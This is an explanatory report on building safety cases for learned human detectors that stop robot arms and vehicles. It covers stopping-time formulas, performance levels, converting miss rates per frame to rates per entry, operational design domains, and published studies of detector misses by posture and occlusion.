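# Safety cases for learned human detectors that stop machines

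## What the stop function does and what a safety case must show

Machines that can crush, cut or run over people often have a safety function that stops them when somebody comes too close. For decades, factories have used simple optical devices to detect the person. Some robot arms, driverless trucks, farm machines and road vehicles now use a learned detector for that step, either alone or with the older devices. A learned detector is a component trained on data, usually a neural network, that reports whether a person is present and where. When it reports someone in the danger zone, the safety system triggers a protective stop, an automatic stop to prevent harm. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the detector does not report a person who is present, and the machine keeps moving. A false stop occurs when the machine stops although nobody is in danger.

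Developers cannot show that a learned detector never misses, but they can argue that misses, together with every other fault in the system, will be rare enough. They usually make this argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

In an example open robot cell, a robot arm works with no fence around it, and cameras monitor the cell at 10 frames per second. People walk into the danger zone 5 times an hour at 1.6 metres per second. Engineers call each entry a demand. A dangerous failure leaves the robot moving when it should have stopped, and the target is fewer than one such failure per million hours.

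### From the camera to the brake

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) splits a stop function into detection, evaluation and reaction. In the open cell, the cameras and the learned detector handle detection. The cameras take a picture every 100 milliseconds, in which time a walking person covers 16 centimetres, and the detector turns each picture into a report. A safety controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, handles evaluation. It applies a rule to the reports, such as "stop if there is a person inside the marked zone", and withdraws the robot's permission to run when the rule calls for a stop. In the reaction step, heavy switches called contactors cut the motor power and the brakes stop the arm.

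The safe state, in which the machine can no longer hurt anyone, is a motionless arm without power. Staying in this state takes no energy or computation. The controller holds the stop until a person resets it by hand.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens timed each stage of stopping a walking robot behind a light curtain. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the controller's input takes 4 to 10, its program cycle 15 to 40, the wireless link normally 30 to 39, and reception on the robot 5 to 20. The mechanical stop takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. The worst case is about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it mechanical. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.8 metres in that time, so the danger zone has to extend well beyond the machine, by what engineers call the separation distance.

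Ding and colleagues' robot walks, so it falls over if it loses power. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which its own control software has to maintain, and they found no established way to certify that the software will do so. An abrupt halt is also dangerous for a car in fast traffic. Robot arms bolted to the floor are simpler to stop safely, and most of the standards were developed around machines like them.

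Many installations slow the machine down before they stop it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with a scanner that monitors two fields. The robot runs at full speed while the outer field is clear, slows proportionally as a person approaches, and stops when they reach the inner field. In the factory trial in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a neural network controlled the slowing and stopping by estimating how much of each zone was occupied. The robot stopped if the estimate exceeded 0.1% in the inner zone, and dropped to 70% of normal speed if it exceeded 0.1% only in the outer zone. The developers call the monitor a research prototype and do not claim that it is certified.

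### What light curtains and laser scanners do

The older devices are conventional safety sensors, which are certired, non-learned and detect any object. A light curtain is a row of light beams between an emitter and a receiver. *What is a safety light curtain?*, by the manufacturer IDEC, explains that the receiver's output stays on only while all the beams arrive in the expected pattern. A hand, a leg or a cardboard box in the beams switches the output off, and the machine stops. A safety laser scanner works without a receiver on the far side. It sends out laser beams in a fan and calculates the distance to an object from the time the light takes to return. If the object is inside the protective zone, the machine stops.

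A light curtain lets the machine run only while light reaches its receiver, so a dead emitter, a cut cable or a film of dirt stops the machine just as a person would. A camera with a learned detector outputs "no person reported" both when the cell is empty and when it has missed somebody, so ordinary electronics can detect a dead camera but not a missed person.

Conventional sensors are also easy to specify. According to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the international standard for laser scanners, the smallest object size and how well the object reflects often describe what a scanner can detect, so a laboratory can make test pieces to those values. The standard does not cover complex classification of the detected object. Another specification, IEC TS 62998-1, fills part of this gap. Its scope, as published by the British standards body BSI, includes sensors that protect people by distinguishing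 them from other objects.

Factories want that distinction because a device that stops for everything stops too often. Pallets have to pass through light curtains, so operators use "muting". The Safety Mag's *Know the benefits and limitations of light curtains, mats, new technologies* describes this as temporarily and completely disabling the sensing field or the stop signal during a harmless part of the cycle. Dust also causes unnecessary stops. IDEC's *Safety-certified presence detection in dust* (2026), a vendor's account of one customer, reports that four scanners from a competitor kept shutting down a metal-plate line when nobody was there. In orchards and fields, leaves and branches reach into the zones that scanners monitor.

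*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the clearest example of why a machine should tell people from vehicles. Its robot arm shares a hall with automated vehicles that carry goods. A collision between the arm and a vehicle is not a safety hazard there, so the arm should keep working when a vehicle passes and stop when a person does. A Fraunhofer IKS demonstrator does this with three zones, for full speed, reduced speed and a stop.

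The reason to use a learned detector here is productivity. A working light curtain already stops the arm for people, but it also stops it for vehicles. Replacing the curtain with a learned detector removes some false stops but adds a new way to miss people, and a safety case has to show that such misses are rare enough. Some sites have simpler remedies. For example, a curtain that evaluates each beam separately can distinguish a tall person from a low pallet, according to the distributor DigiKey.

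### Broken parts and functional insufficiencies

Industry grades machine safety functions on two scales. ISO 13849-1 uses Performance Levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. Each level on either scale corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Performance Level | Safety Integrity Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
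| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |

The robot cell's target, fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, is the upper edge of PL d and SIL 2. Conventional hardware can easily meet it. The failure rate of a whole stop chain is the sum of the rates of its parts, as the sensor maker SICK explains in *Changes to IEC 61496 and Their Consequences for Using Electro-Sensitive Protective Devices* (2015). Ding and colleagues quote a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which detection contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, evaluation 5.0 and reaction 1.45. The total, a little over 7, is less than one per cent of the robot cell's limit of 1,000 per billion hours. In the reference design, though, "detection" means a person pressing a button, so the hardware doesn't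 have to recognise anyone.

*IEC 62061*, from the equipment maker Pilz, gives the SIL limits as limits on the rate of dangerous random hardware failures, such as a contactor welding shut or a memory chip failing. Engineers can use component data to estimate how often these failures happen, and they can add a second part so that the two check each other.

A learned detector can fail even when nothing in it is broken. Engineers call a dangerous limit in what a working component can do a functional insufficiency. The circumstance that turns the limit into a failure is a triggering condition, a term from road-vehicle safety. The triggering conditions Kurzidem and colleagues identified include a person bending down to tie a shoe and a person whose body is hidden behind the box they are carrying. On a test set with many hard cases of this sort, their detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people,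 about a quarter. That figure is a poor guide to an ordinary shift, where most people walk upright in plain view. But no self-test of the computer would have found anything wrong, and a second copy of the same network on a second computer would have missed the same people.

The distinction between how reliable a sensor's hardware is and how well it detects people is older than machine learning. In DGUV's *Relationship between the type of an ESPE and the SIL/PL* (2015), the German accident insurers' institute complained that some makers of light barriers and scanners had applied SIL ratings to hardware reliability alone. This meant a sensor could have top-rated electronics but a mediocre way of detecting people. The sensor standard IEC 61496-1 therefore sorts devices into types that also reflect optical performance and the detection principle, and it matches each type to a PL and a SIL. For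 PL d, a buyer needs a Type 3 device, or a Type 4 device if it is a light curtain, because light curtains come only in Types 2 and 4.

Classical functional safety deals with design weaknesses mostly through disciplined development. Engineers write a specification of what the component must do and check the design and code against it. Kurzidem and colleagues point out the paradox that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write such a specification, for example of what defines a human. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training and test data stand in for the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

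### The operational design domain

The nearest substitute for a specification is a careful description of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the detector is meant to work, such as lighting, layout, clothing and speeds. Kurzidem and colleagues organise theirs under environment, scenery and dynamic elements, and attach limits and assumptions to each entry. The entry for human movement, for example, allows walking at up to 1.6 metres per second, arms and legs moving at up to 2 metres per second, and acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared. Someone who sprints through the hall is outside the ODD, so the detector's test results do not cover them.

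The ODD guides data collection, because developers can check each entry for gaps in the data, and it limits what the safety case has to prove. The conditions it specifies must also hold during operation. The National Academies report warns that if a machine relies on a learned component to check whether it is inside its ODD, that check will make errors too. The conditions are easier to control and check in a factory than on a road, because the owner can control the lighting, set rules for workwear and measure brightness with a simple light sensor.

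An out-of-distribution input is unlike the detector's training data, and it can be inside or outside the ODD. If the ODD allows fire-protection suits but the training images contain none, a worker in such a suit is out of distribution but inside the ODD, so the safety case must address that worker.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, define the three parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system. Evidence is factual material, such as a test record. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. No test can support or refute a claim as vague as "the system is adequately safe", so the author makes it more precise and then splits it into sub-claims until each one can rest directly on evidence.

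There are two main notations for drawing such an argument. Bloomfield and colleagues use the claims, arguments and evidence notation. The other, goal structuring notation, came out of the University of York in the 1990s and has much the same content. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds the strategy for breaking the goal down, a circle holds a solution, which is a reference to evidence, and a rounded box holds context such as the ODD. Arrows connect these from the top claim down to the evidence, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

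A tidy diagram can hide a bad argument, so Bloomfield and colleagues have safety case writers write down "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail. Some defeaters contradict the claim, as a recorded miss would contradict "the detector reports everyone who enters". Others undercut the evidence for it. For example, if all the test images came from the same week as the training images, the test result may be accurate but give the claim very little support.

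Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that the classical safety case suits AI badly because it presumes fixed specifications and known ways of failing. Their main concern is generative models, whose abilities developers discover only after training. A person detector has a narrow task, and its owner can freeze it so that the same image gives the same output. But like generative models, it lacks a specification, and that alone changes what the safety case must contain.

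### A skeleton for the robot cell

For the open robot cell, the top claim could be that the stop function fails dangerously less than once per million hours within the stated ODD. Six sub-claims support it.

1. The requirement on the detector is right. The target is a rate per hour, while a detector misses people one entry at a time, so someone has to convert one into the other. The evidence is a risk assessment, measured stopping times and a count of entries on the actual floor. If people come in 10 times an hour instead of 5, the same detector causes twice as many dangerous failures.

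2. The detector meets that requirement inside the ODD. This needs tests on people and scenes that the developers kept out of training, spread over all the conditions in the ODD, with results that count missed entries and not only missed frames. It also needs records of how the developers collected and labelled the data. Bloomfield and colleagues draw on both trials and the development process in their template for a learned sensor.

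3. Unfamiliar inputs are caught. The usual means is a runtime monitor, a separate check, during operation, on whether the detector's output can be trusted. The evidence comes from deliberately strange inputs: how many of them set off the monitor, how quickly, and how many false stops it causes on normal days. The National Academies report notes that novelty detection is never perfect, so an honest version of this sub-claim carries a number.

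4. Another channel covers what remains. Kurzidem and colleagues add a conventional motion detector, which can pick up a crouching person whom the network misses, though presumably not one who lies still. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, a 2025 work on orchard machines, proposes a cross-check between channels: if one reports a person within 4 metres and another finds no high-visibility vest, the machine may stop. The evidence has to concern the overlap. A common-cause miss is an entry that two channels both miss for the same reason, and a second channel helps only as far as such misses are rare.

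5. The hardware and software are sound. Here the classical methods apply almost unchanged: component failure rates, self-tests, code review, measured response times. The case should also show that the network running in the cell is the one that went through the tests, and that its computer is fit for the purpose. Ding and colleagues could make no PL or SIL claim for the software on their robot, because it ran on an ordinary computer with no safety rating.

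6. Someone watches performance in use. Lamps age, the layout changes and the company buys new overalls. The evidence is a working procedure, with logs of every disagreement between channels, a rule for who may shut the cell down, and fresh tests after any change to the network or the room.

The notation of Bloomfield and colleagues also requires a side claim that the six together are enough. That claim deserves a real attempt at refutation. All six, for instance, concern people who come into the zone, so they don't cover a technician who is already standing behind the arm when it restarts. The manual reset protects that technician, but only if whoever presses the button can see the whole cell.

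Monitoring in use is also the only way to check the rest of the safety case against what actually happens. A cell that runs around the clock has about 43,800 entries a year, but if it just met its target, the chance of a dangerous failure in that year would be under one per cent. A year without a dangerous failure is therefore only weak evidence that the cell meets its target, while a single failure would be strong evidence that some part of the safety case is wrong.

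## From the risk of injury to a requirement on the detector

A risk assessment for the open robot cell starts with the injury a moving arm could cause by striking a person and ends with a limit on how often the stop function may fail. The IEC report behind iTeh Standards' *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* combines the severity of the harm with how often people are exposed to the hazard, how probable a hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid or limit the harm. In the cell, the arm can cause a serious injury, people come in every 12 minutes on average, and someone facing away has little chance of avoiding the arm. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that collaborative robot applications commonly target PL d. The cell's target of one dangerous failure per million hours is the upper limit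 of that level.

This limit covers the whole stop function, from camera to brake. Developers cannot train or test a detector against it directly, because a detector only turns images into reports. They need to know how quickly the detector must report someone who enters, how often it may fail to do so, and how many false stops are acceptable at the site.

### How quickly the detector must report

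The time limit comes from the distance between the edge of the danger zone and the machine. ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate it, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the current edition, from 2024:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance. K is the speed of approach, 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm. T is the overall response time, from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine is safe. On a new machine, engineers can measure ten stops and use the longest, or add up the control system's response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. DDS is the distance a part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts, such as a hand passing between two light beams. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, the 2024 edition covers reaching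 over, through and under the detection field, and gives fixed values for a person who approaches parallel to it. Z allows for factors such as measurement error, reflections and fading brakes.

In the robot cell, the designers give the detector three frames, or 0.3 seconds, to report a person. Processing takes another 0.1 seconds and braking 0.5, so T is 0.9 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.44 metres in that time. The separation distance also includes DDS and Z, so it must be at least 1.44 metres. Each further frame allowed for detection adds 0.16 metres.

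The three frames allow for the worst-case timing. If somebody crosses the edge just after the cameras take a picture, the next three pictures come 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds later.

For a light curtain, the manufacturer can state a maximum response time. A neural network can also process each picture within a fixed time, but it may recognise a person in the first picture, in the fifth, or not at all. So the designers have to choose a deadline and count every later report as a miss. The draft IEC standard for safety-related sensors (IEC, 2026) likewise defines a "failure to danger" to include a safety function not working within the stated response time.

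The safety case must also carry over the formula's limits. ISO (2024) does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and older. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 3.6 metres in the cell's 0.9 seconds and reach the arm while it was still moving, even if the detector worked perfectly. The site has to protect runners by other means, such as barriers that prevent a straight run.

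### When the machine moves too

If the hazard can move towards the person, the formula gets another term, SM, for the distance the machine covers before it stops. An automated vehicle that travels at 1 metre per second, with the same 0.4 seconds of reaction and 0.5 seconds of braking as the cell, rolls 0.4 metres before the brakes act and another 0.25 metres while they slow it evenly to a halt. This raises the distance from 1.44 to 2.09 metres, before allowances. Pilz's version also covers a vehicle that is still accelerating when the control system reacts. Ding and colleagues' walking robot could also move towards a person, so they limited its route and commanded speed to bound how fast the two might approach each other.

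Robot arms that slow down as a person approaches follow a rule called speed and separation monitoring. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) traces the rule from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 into the 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218, which has the distance formulas in a binding annex. At every moment, the gap between the person and the arm must be at least:

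- the distance the person covers while the arm reacts and brakes,
- plus the distance the arm covers while it reacts,
- plus the arm's braking distance,
- plus allowances for reach and for errors in the measured positions of both.

If the arm moves at 2 metres per second towards the person and brakes evenly to a halt in 0.5 seconds, the person covers 1.44 metres before it stops. The arm covers 0.8 metres before braking starts and 0.5 metres while it brakes, so the required gap is 2.74 metres, excluding allowances. At 1 metre per second, the same brakes take 0.25 seconds and the gap shrinks to about 1.57 metres. This calculation usually assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed while the robot brakes. The controller in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the person's acceleration instead, and relies on the allowance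 to cover the jerkiness of real movement.

The fixed distance of 1.44 metres runs from the edge of the zone to the nearest point the arm could ever reach, while the 2.74 metres run to the arm's current position. Speed and separation monitoring can therefore save floor space even though its distance is longer, but it requires more of the detector. The detector has to report how far away a person is, not only that somebody is inside a zone, and any error in that distance goes into the allowance.

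### How often it may miss an entry

At 5 entries an hour, there are 5 million entries in a million hours of operation. If the stop function may fail dangerously at most once in that time, the detector may miss at most one of those entries, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per entry. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses the same relation for driverless freight trains, where the rate of dangerous failures equals the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of a miss.

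That figure applies if the whole allowance goes to the detector. If hardware faults in the cameras, the computer and the rest of the chain take up a fifth of the allowance, the limit for misses drops to 1.6 in 10 million.

Not every miss ends in an injury, because people often see the arm coming and step aside. The target set in the risk assessment already accounts for this chance of avoiding harm, so the safety case cannot count it a second time to relax the requirement.

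The rate of dangerous failures depends as much on how often people are near the machine as on how good the detector is. Thumm and colleagues tracked a person near a robot with a stereo camera and bounded the rate of dangerous failures at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just inside PL d. They describe this result as necessary but not sufficient for PL d. The bound holds for a test in which the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. At 23 minutes an hour, the same tracking errors would presumably cause about ten times as many dangerous failures, which is outside PL d.

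### Misses per frame

Developers usually measure a detector frame by frame, so they need to convert between miss rates per frame and miss rates per entry. The result depends heavily on whether misses in successive frames are independent.

Suppose a detector misses a person in 5% of frames, and the arm stops if the detector reports a person in at least one of three frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a person in all three frames is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. At 5 entries an hour, that is one dangerous failure every 1,600 hours on average. If the detector instead misses the same 5% of people in every frame, the arm fails to stop for one entry in 20, or once every four hours.

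The same calculation in reverse gives the highest miss rate per frame that the cell could tolerate. Some designers require two reports before they stop the machine, so that a single false report does not stop it.

| Reports needed to stop the arm | How misses in successive frames relate | Highest tolerable miss rate per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 frames | independent | 1 in 170 |
| 2 of 3 frames | independent | 1 in 3,900 |
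| 2 of 4 frames | independent | 1 in 270 |
| any of these | the detector misses every frame of an entry or none | 1 in 5 million |

If misses were independent, a fourth frame would be well worth the extra 16 centimetres of floor, because the designers could use a detector that misses 14 times as often. But a person in the cell moves only 16 centimetres between frames, so somebody whose body is hidden behind a box in one frame is probably still hidden in the next two. For such people, the last row of the table is the most accurate.

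Dividing the hourly limit by the number of images errs in the other direction, making the requirement too strict. The cameras take 36,000 images an hour, which would allow about 3 errors in 100 billion images. But most of those images show an empty cell, where the detector cannot miss anyone, and missing a person in a single image rarely matters. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that standards rate seldom-used parts by failures per use and parts in continuous operation by failures per hour, neither of which is a rate per image.

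Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the conversion in full for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network detects the sign in pictures from a forward camera. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system has 12 pictures in which to find the sign and confirms it if the network detects it in at least 6. Treating the pictures as independent, Pai calculates that the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of pictures and still meet this limit, and sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

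Pai accepts that the pictures are not independent, since they come from one video. He argues that developers can assume independence when writing the requirement, but must verify the system on real, correlated sequences. This verification is essential because a network that missed 10% of signs in every picture of them, and never missed the others, would satisfy the limit per picture but fail in 10% of taxi operations, 500 times the allowed rate. Pai's requirements also include the limit per taxi operation, which is the one that protects the aircraft.

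The requirement for the robot cell therefore has to be stated per entry. Inside the ODD, when a person crosses the edge of the zone at up to 1.6 metres per second, the detector must report them within 0.3 seconds, failing in fewer than 2 of 10 million entries. A rate per frame is useful as a target during development.

### Whether misses belong on an hourly scale

This derivation expresses missed detections as a rate per hour, a measure designed for hardware faults. ISO still defines detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces in a specified zone, and nobody assigns this ability a probability.

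In 2016, *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* hypothesized, for field robots, that safety levels do not directly apply to detection algorithms because they concern functional safety and not performance. That leaves no stated limit on how many people a vision system may miss. A test piece cannot supply this limit for a learned detector, because the cylinder that represents a leg in laser scanner tests does not resemble the people in a network's training photographs.

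There are two good reasons to be uneasy about putting misses on the hourly scale. One is that hardware faults last longer than misses. A contactor that welds shut stays shut until a test finds the fault or somebody walks in, and somebody walks into the cell within minutes. The contactor therefore causes about as many dangerous failures at 5 entries an hour as at 10, whereas misses cause twice as many at 10.

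The other reason is that a contactor's failure rate depends mostly on the contactor itself, while a detector's miss rate depends on who walks in. Suppose the detector misses everyone who enters crouching and nobody else. It would detect everyone in a hall where people never crouch, but in a hall where one entry in 1,000 is by a crouching person, the arm would fail to stop once every 200 hours, 5,000 times more often than the target allows.

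Still, the hourly figure has a clear meaning. Pai notes that a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same picture, so the randomness comes from which pictures arrive. As long as the mix of people, poses and lighting stays stable, the share of missed entries is a probability. Multiplying it by the number of entries per hour gives a rate that engineers can add to the hardware's failure rate. This calculation is sound for a particular cell with a stated mix of entries, but a manufacturer who printed "10⁻⁶ per hour" on the detector's data sheet would be claiming that rate for every customer's floor, whatever its mix of entries.

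### How IEC TS 62998 joins the two

The sensor standard IEC 61496 covers only specific technologies and typical indoor conditions, according to the introduction to IEC's 2026 draft. The general standards for control systems apply to any technology but give too little guidance on whether a sensor will detect the person in conditions such as fog or low sun. IEC TS 62998-1, from 2019, connects the two. It sorts sensors into performance classes that correspond to PL and SIL, and sets a minimum probability of a correct output for each class.

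Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, proposed using this rule for learned components. The sensor's output has to be right with a probability P that satisfies:

P > 1 − L/D

L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. For the cell, L/D = 10⁻⁶ / 5 = 2 × 10⁻⁷, as before.

The specification also has ready-made values. Class D, which corresponds to PL d, allows 2.5 wrong outputs in 10 million, and class E, which corresponds to SIL 3, allows 2.5 in 100 million. Dividing the upper limits of PL d and SIL 3 by these values gives 4 demands an hour in both cases. The robot cell has 5, so a sensor that only just met class D would be slightly too weak for it. A site with 40 entries an hour would need a sensor with a tenth of the wrong outputs the class allows.

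Morikawa and Matsubara applied the rule to a network that estimates distance. They suggested modelling its errors as a normal distribution and choosing a safety margin wide enough to contain the required share of them. At class E, the margin would extend more than five standard deviations from the centre, where the result depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. They rated the approach as cheap but noted a lack of experience with it.

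IEC circulated the draft of a full international standard, IEC 62998-1, in February 2026, which would replace the 2019 specification. National committees had until 1 May to vote on it, and the standard is still unpublished. One table in the draft sets minimum probabilities for correct decisions and measurements at high demand rates, and another limits the loss of detection capability due to environmental influences, such as weather. The additions include requirements on security vulnerabilities and on the simulation models that developers use in design and testing.

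A companion specification, IEC TS 62998-3 (IEC, 2023), covers algorithms, with separate flowcharts for those that engineers write from requirements and those that learn from training data. It says that manufacturers of sensors that use visible light should consider at least the geometry, position, speed, acceleration and material of the objects, and it gives reference values for how much light skin and clothes reflect. These properties suit a test piece better than a neural network, whose output may also depend on whether the outline of a crouching person resembles the people in its training images. A manufacturer can use the rule for P to calculate the required probability, but still has to find the conditions in which the detector fails and show that it achieves that probability.

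### Requirements for a car at a pedestrian crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives requirements for a detector without using a failure rate. The top requirement is that a self-driving car "shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing". The operational design domain is British roads in daylight and varying weather, and Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing.

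They then derive the requirements for the network. The car travels at up to 60 kilometres an hour and should brake comfortably, so the detector has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. It may miss a person in no more than 1 of 5 frames, and must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. An occasional miss is considered acceptable because the camera takes 30 pictures a second and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame.

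Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 kilometres an hour each second. A car at 60 kilometres an hour would then stop in 3 seconds and 25 metres, half the 50 metres they give. The other 25 metres would leave 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and decide to brake. That is a reasonable allowance, but their derivation does not state it. A safety case should state it, because a slower computer or a longer confirmation rule would use it up.

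They then turned the requirements on the detector into requirements on its data. The pictures must show the kinds of crossings found in Britain, people of different ages, sizes and poses, partly hidden people, and the effects of faults such as a scratched lens. They must also include pedestrians as far away as the braking distance requires. The labelled box around each person must contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension, because a looser box would make it impossible to check the 50-centimetre limit.

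The team checked a public data set of driving videos against this list and found gaps that a miss rate alone would not have revealed. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and included no British crossings, fog, running pedestrians, umbrellas or people with disabilities. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The trained network had an average miss rate of 29% for people more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. People far from the car look small, so the network did worst at the distances that matter most for stopping. These averages combine several detector settings, so they cannot be compared directly with the limit of 1 in 5 frames, and the team could not test that limit on tracked pedestrians.

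This method's strength is that it gives each requirement a reason that a reviewer can dispute. But the requirement "no more than 1 in 5 frames" does not limit how often the detector may break it. To claim a rate of dangerous failures, the developers would also need to know how many pedestrians the car meets per hour, and in what share of those encounters the detector may exceed the limit.

### Why false stops need a limit too

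Gauerhof and colleagues mention that a vehicle should not stop unnecessarily, but set the matter aside. Their assumptions make such stops more likely, because the car treats everyone within a metre of the crossing as about to cross. On a road, a false stop can cause a crash. If both cars brake equally hard, a driver who follows one second behind and takes one and a half seconds to react will hit the car that is stopping. Pai's aircraft analysis treats false alerts and missing alerts as malfunctions of the same function, with a single limit for both.

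In a factory, false stops usually create danger later, through how people respond to them. If the cell's detector reports a person who isn't there in one of every 100,000 pictures, and one report stops the arm, the cell halts about three times in an eight-hour shift. Each time, somebody has to check the cell and reset it by hand. Workers under pressure to meet a quota may lower the detector's sensitivity, cover a camera or find a way to run the arm without it. IEC's draft lists both bypassing and loss of the safety function as ways that faults and errors lead to additional risk.

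The requirement allows almost no time with the detector switched off. At 5 entries an hour, one eight-hour shift without it means 40 unprotected entries. If people kept entering at that rate and nothing else stopped the arm, a total of six seconds without the detector in a year of continuous operation would use up the whole allowance of one dangerous failure per million hours.

The requirement on the detector should also include a maximum number of false stops, which the site can set by asking how many its operators will tolerate before they start working around them. Most detectors report a person when their confidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false stops, so the detector has to meet the limits on both at the threshold it will use in the cell.

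## How learned detectors miss people

A detector can miss a person because conditions on the site have moved outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD), because the training data included nobody like them, or even when the scene is entirely ordinary. Engineers often call all three "edge cases", but each needs a different remedy.

Suppose the ODD of the open robot cell requires the hall lamps to be on. If a fuse blows and only the emergency lights still work, the cell is outside its ODD, and a light sensor should stop the arm without relying on the detector.

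On another day, with the lamps on, a visitor in a wheelchair enters the zone. The operational design domain (ODD) covers everyone who may enter the hall, but nobody in the training pictures uses a wheelchair, so the input is out of distribution but inside the ODD. The visitor has broken no rule, so the developers have to collect pictures of wheelchair users or show that a runtime monitor or a second sensor covers the gap.

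A detector sometimes misses a worker who walks in upright, in good light and in the usual overalls, like thousands of people in the training pictures. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would probably not react, because the picture is familiar. More data may make such misses rarer, but some will remain, and the safety case has to account for them.

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) measured how often networks miss people in plain view. They trained 44 networks on street scenes and tested them on 348 clearly visible people who were close enough that a car at 30 kilometres an hour would have to brake. Even with the confidence threshold at 0.01, low enough for the networks to report almost anything resembling a person, seven of the 44 each missed one person. These were single pictures, not entries into the cell,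 but one miss in 348 is far above the cell's limit of 2 in 10 million. At the threshold that minimised these misses, even the best network reported an average of 0.48 "ghosts" (people where there was nothing like a person) per picture. At 10 frames per second, that would be almost five ghosts a second, which would keep the arm from ever running.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analyse what can happen when a machine's check that it is within its ODD fails. Their example is a car feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. If the perception software wrongly accepts a road, drivers may let go where they need to steer. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, this function fell below the lowest safety level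 because the driver stays responsible. Abbaspour and colleagues then applied ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, and found that the same error could cause severe injuries. They require the car to confirm its location with different kinds of sensing.

### Hidden bodies and postures

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of misses by posture, covering eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians in pictures from 31 European cities. The data set marks 17 points on each body, such as the knees and wrists, and records whether each is visible. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of people on average, from 6% for the best to 42% for the worst.

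Hidden ankles, knees or hips raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for hidden wrists, elbows or shoulders and 5 for hidden eyes, ears or noses. On a street, the person missed is typically standing behind a parked car. In a factory, it would be someone behind a pallet or workbench, whom the camera sees only from the waist up. The figures do not isolate the effect of any single joint, because someone whose ankles are hidden usually has hidden knees as well.

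How much of the body is visible makes an even bigger difference in the published results that Feifel and colleagues collected. Average miss rates were 6 to 7% for people who were at least 90% visible and 33 to 53% for people who were less than 65% visible.

Ordinary postures also affect how often detectors miss people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the miss rate was about 7 percentage points higher for people standing with straight legs close together than for people with bent or spread legs. Almost 39% of the people in the pictures stood with their legs together. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3 points higher than for people seen from the front, and 6 points higher than for people seen from behind. These differences persisted among people who appeared large in the picture, so small size does not explain them.

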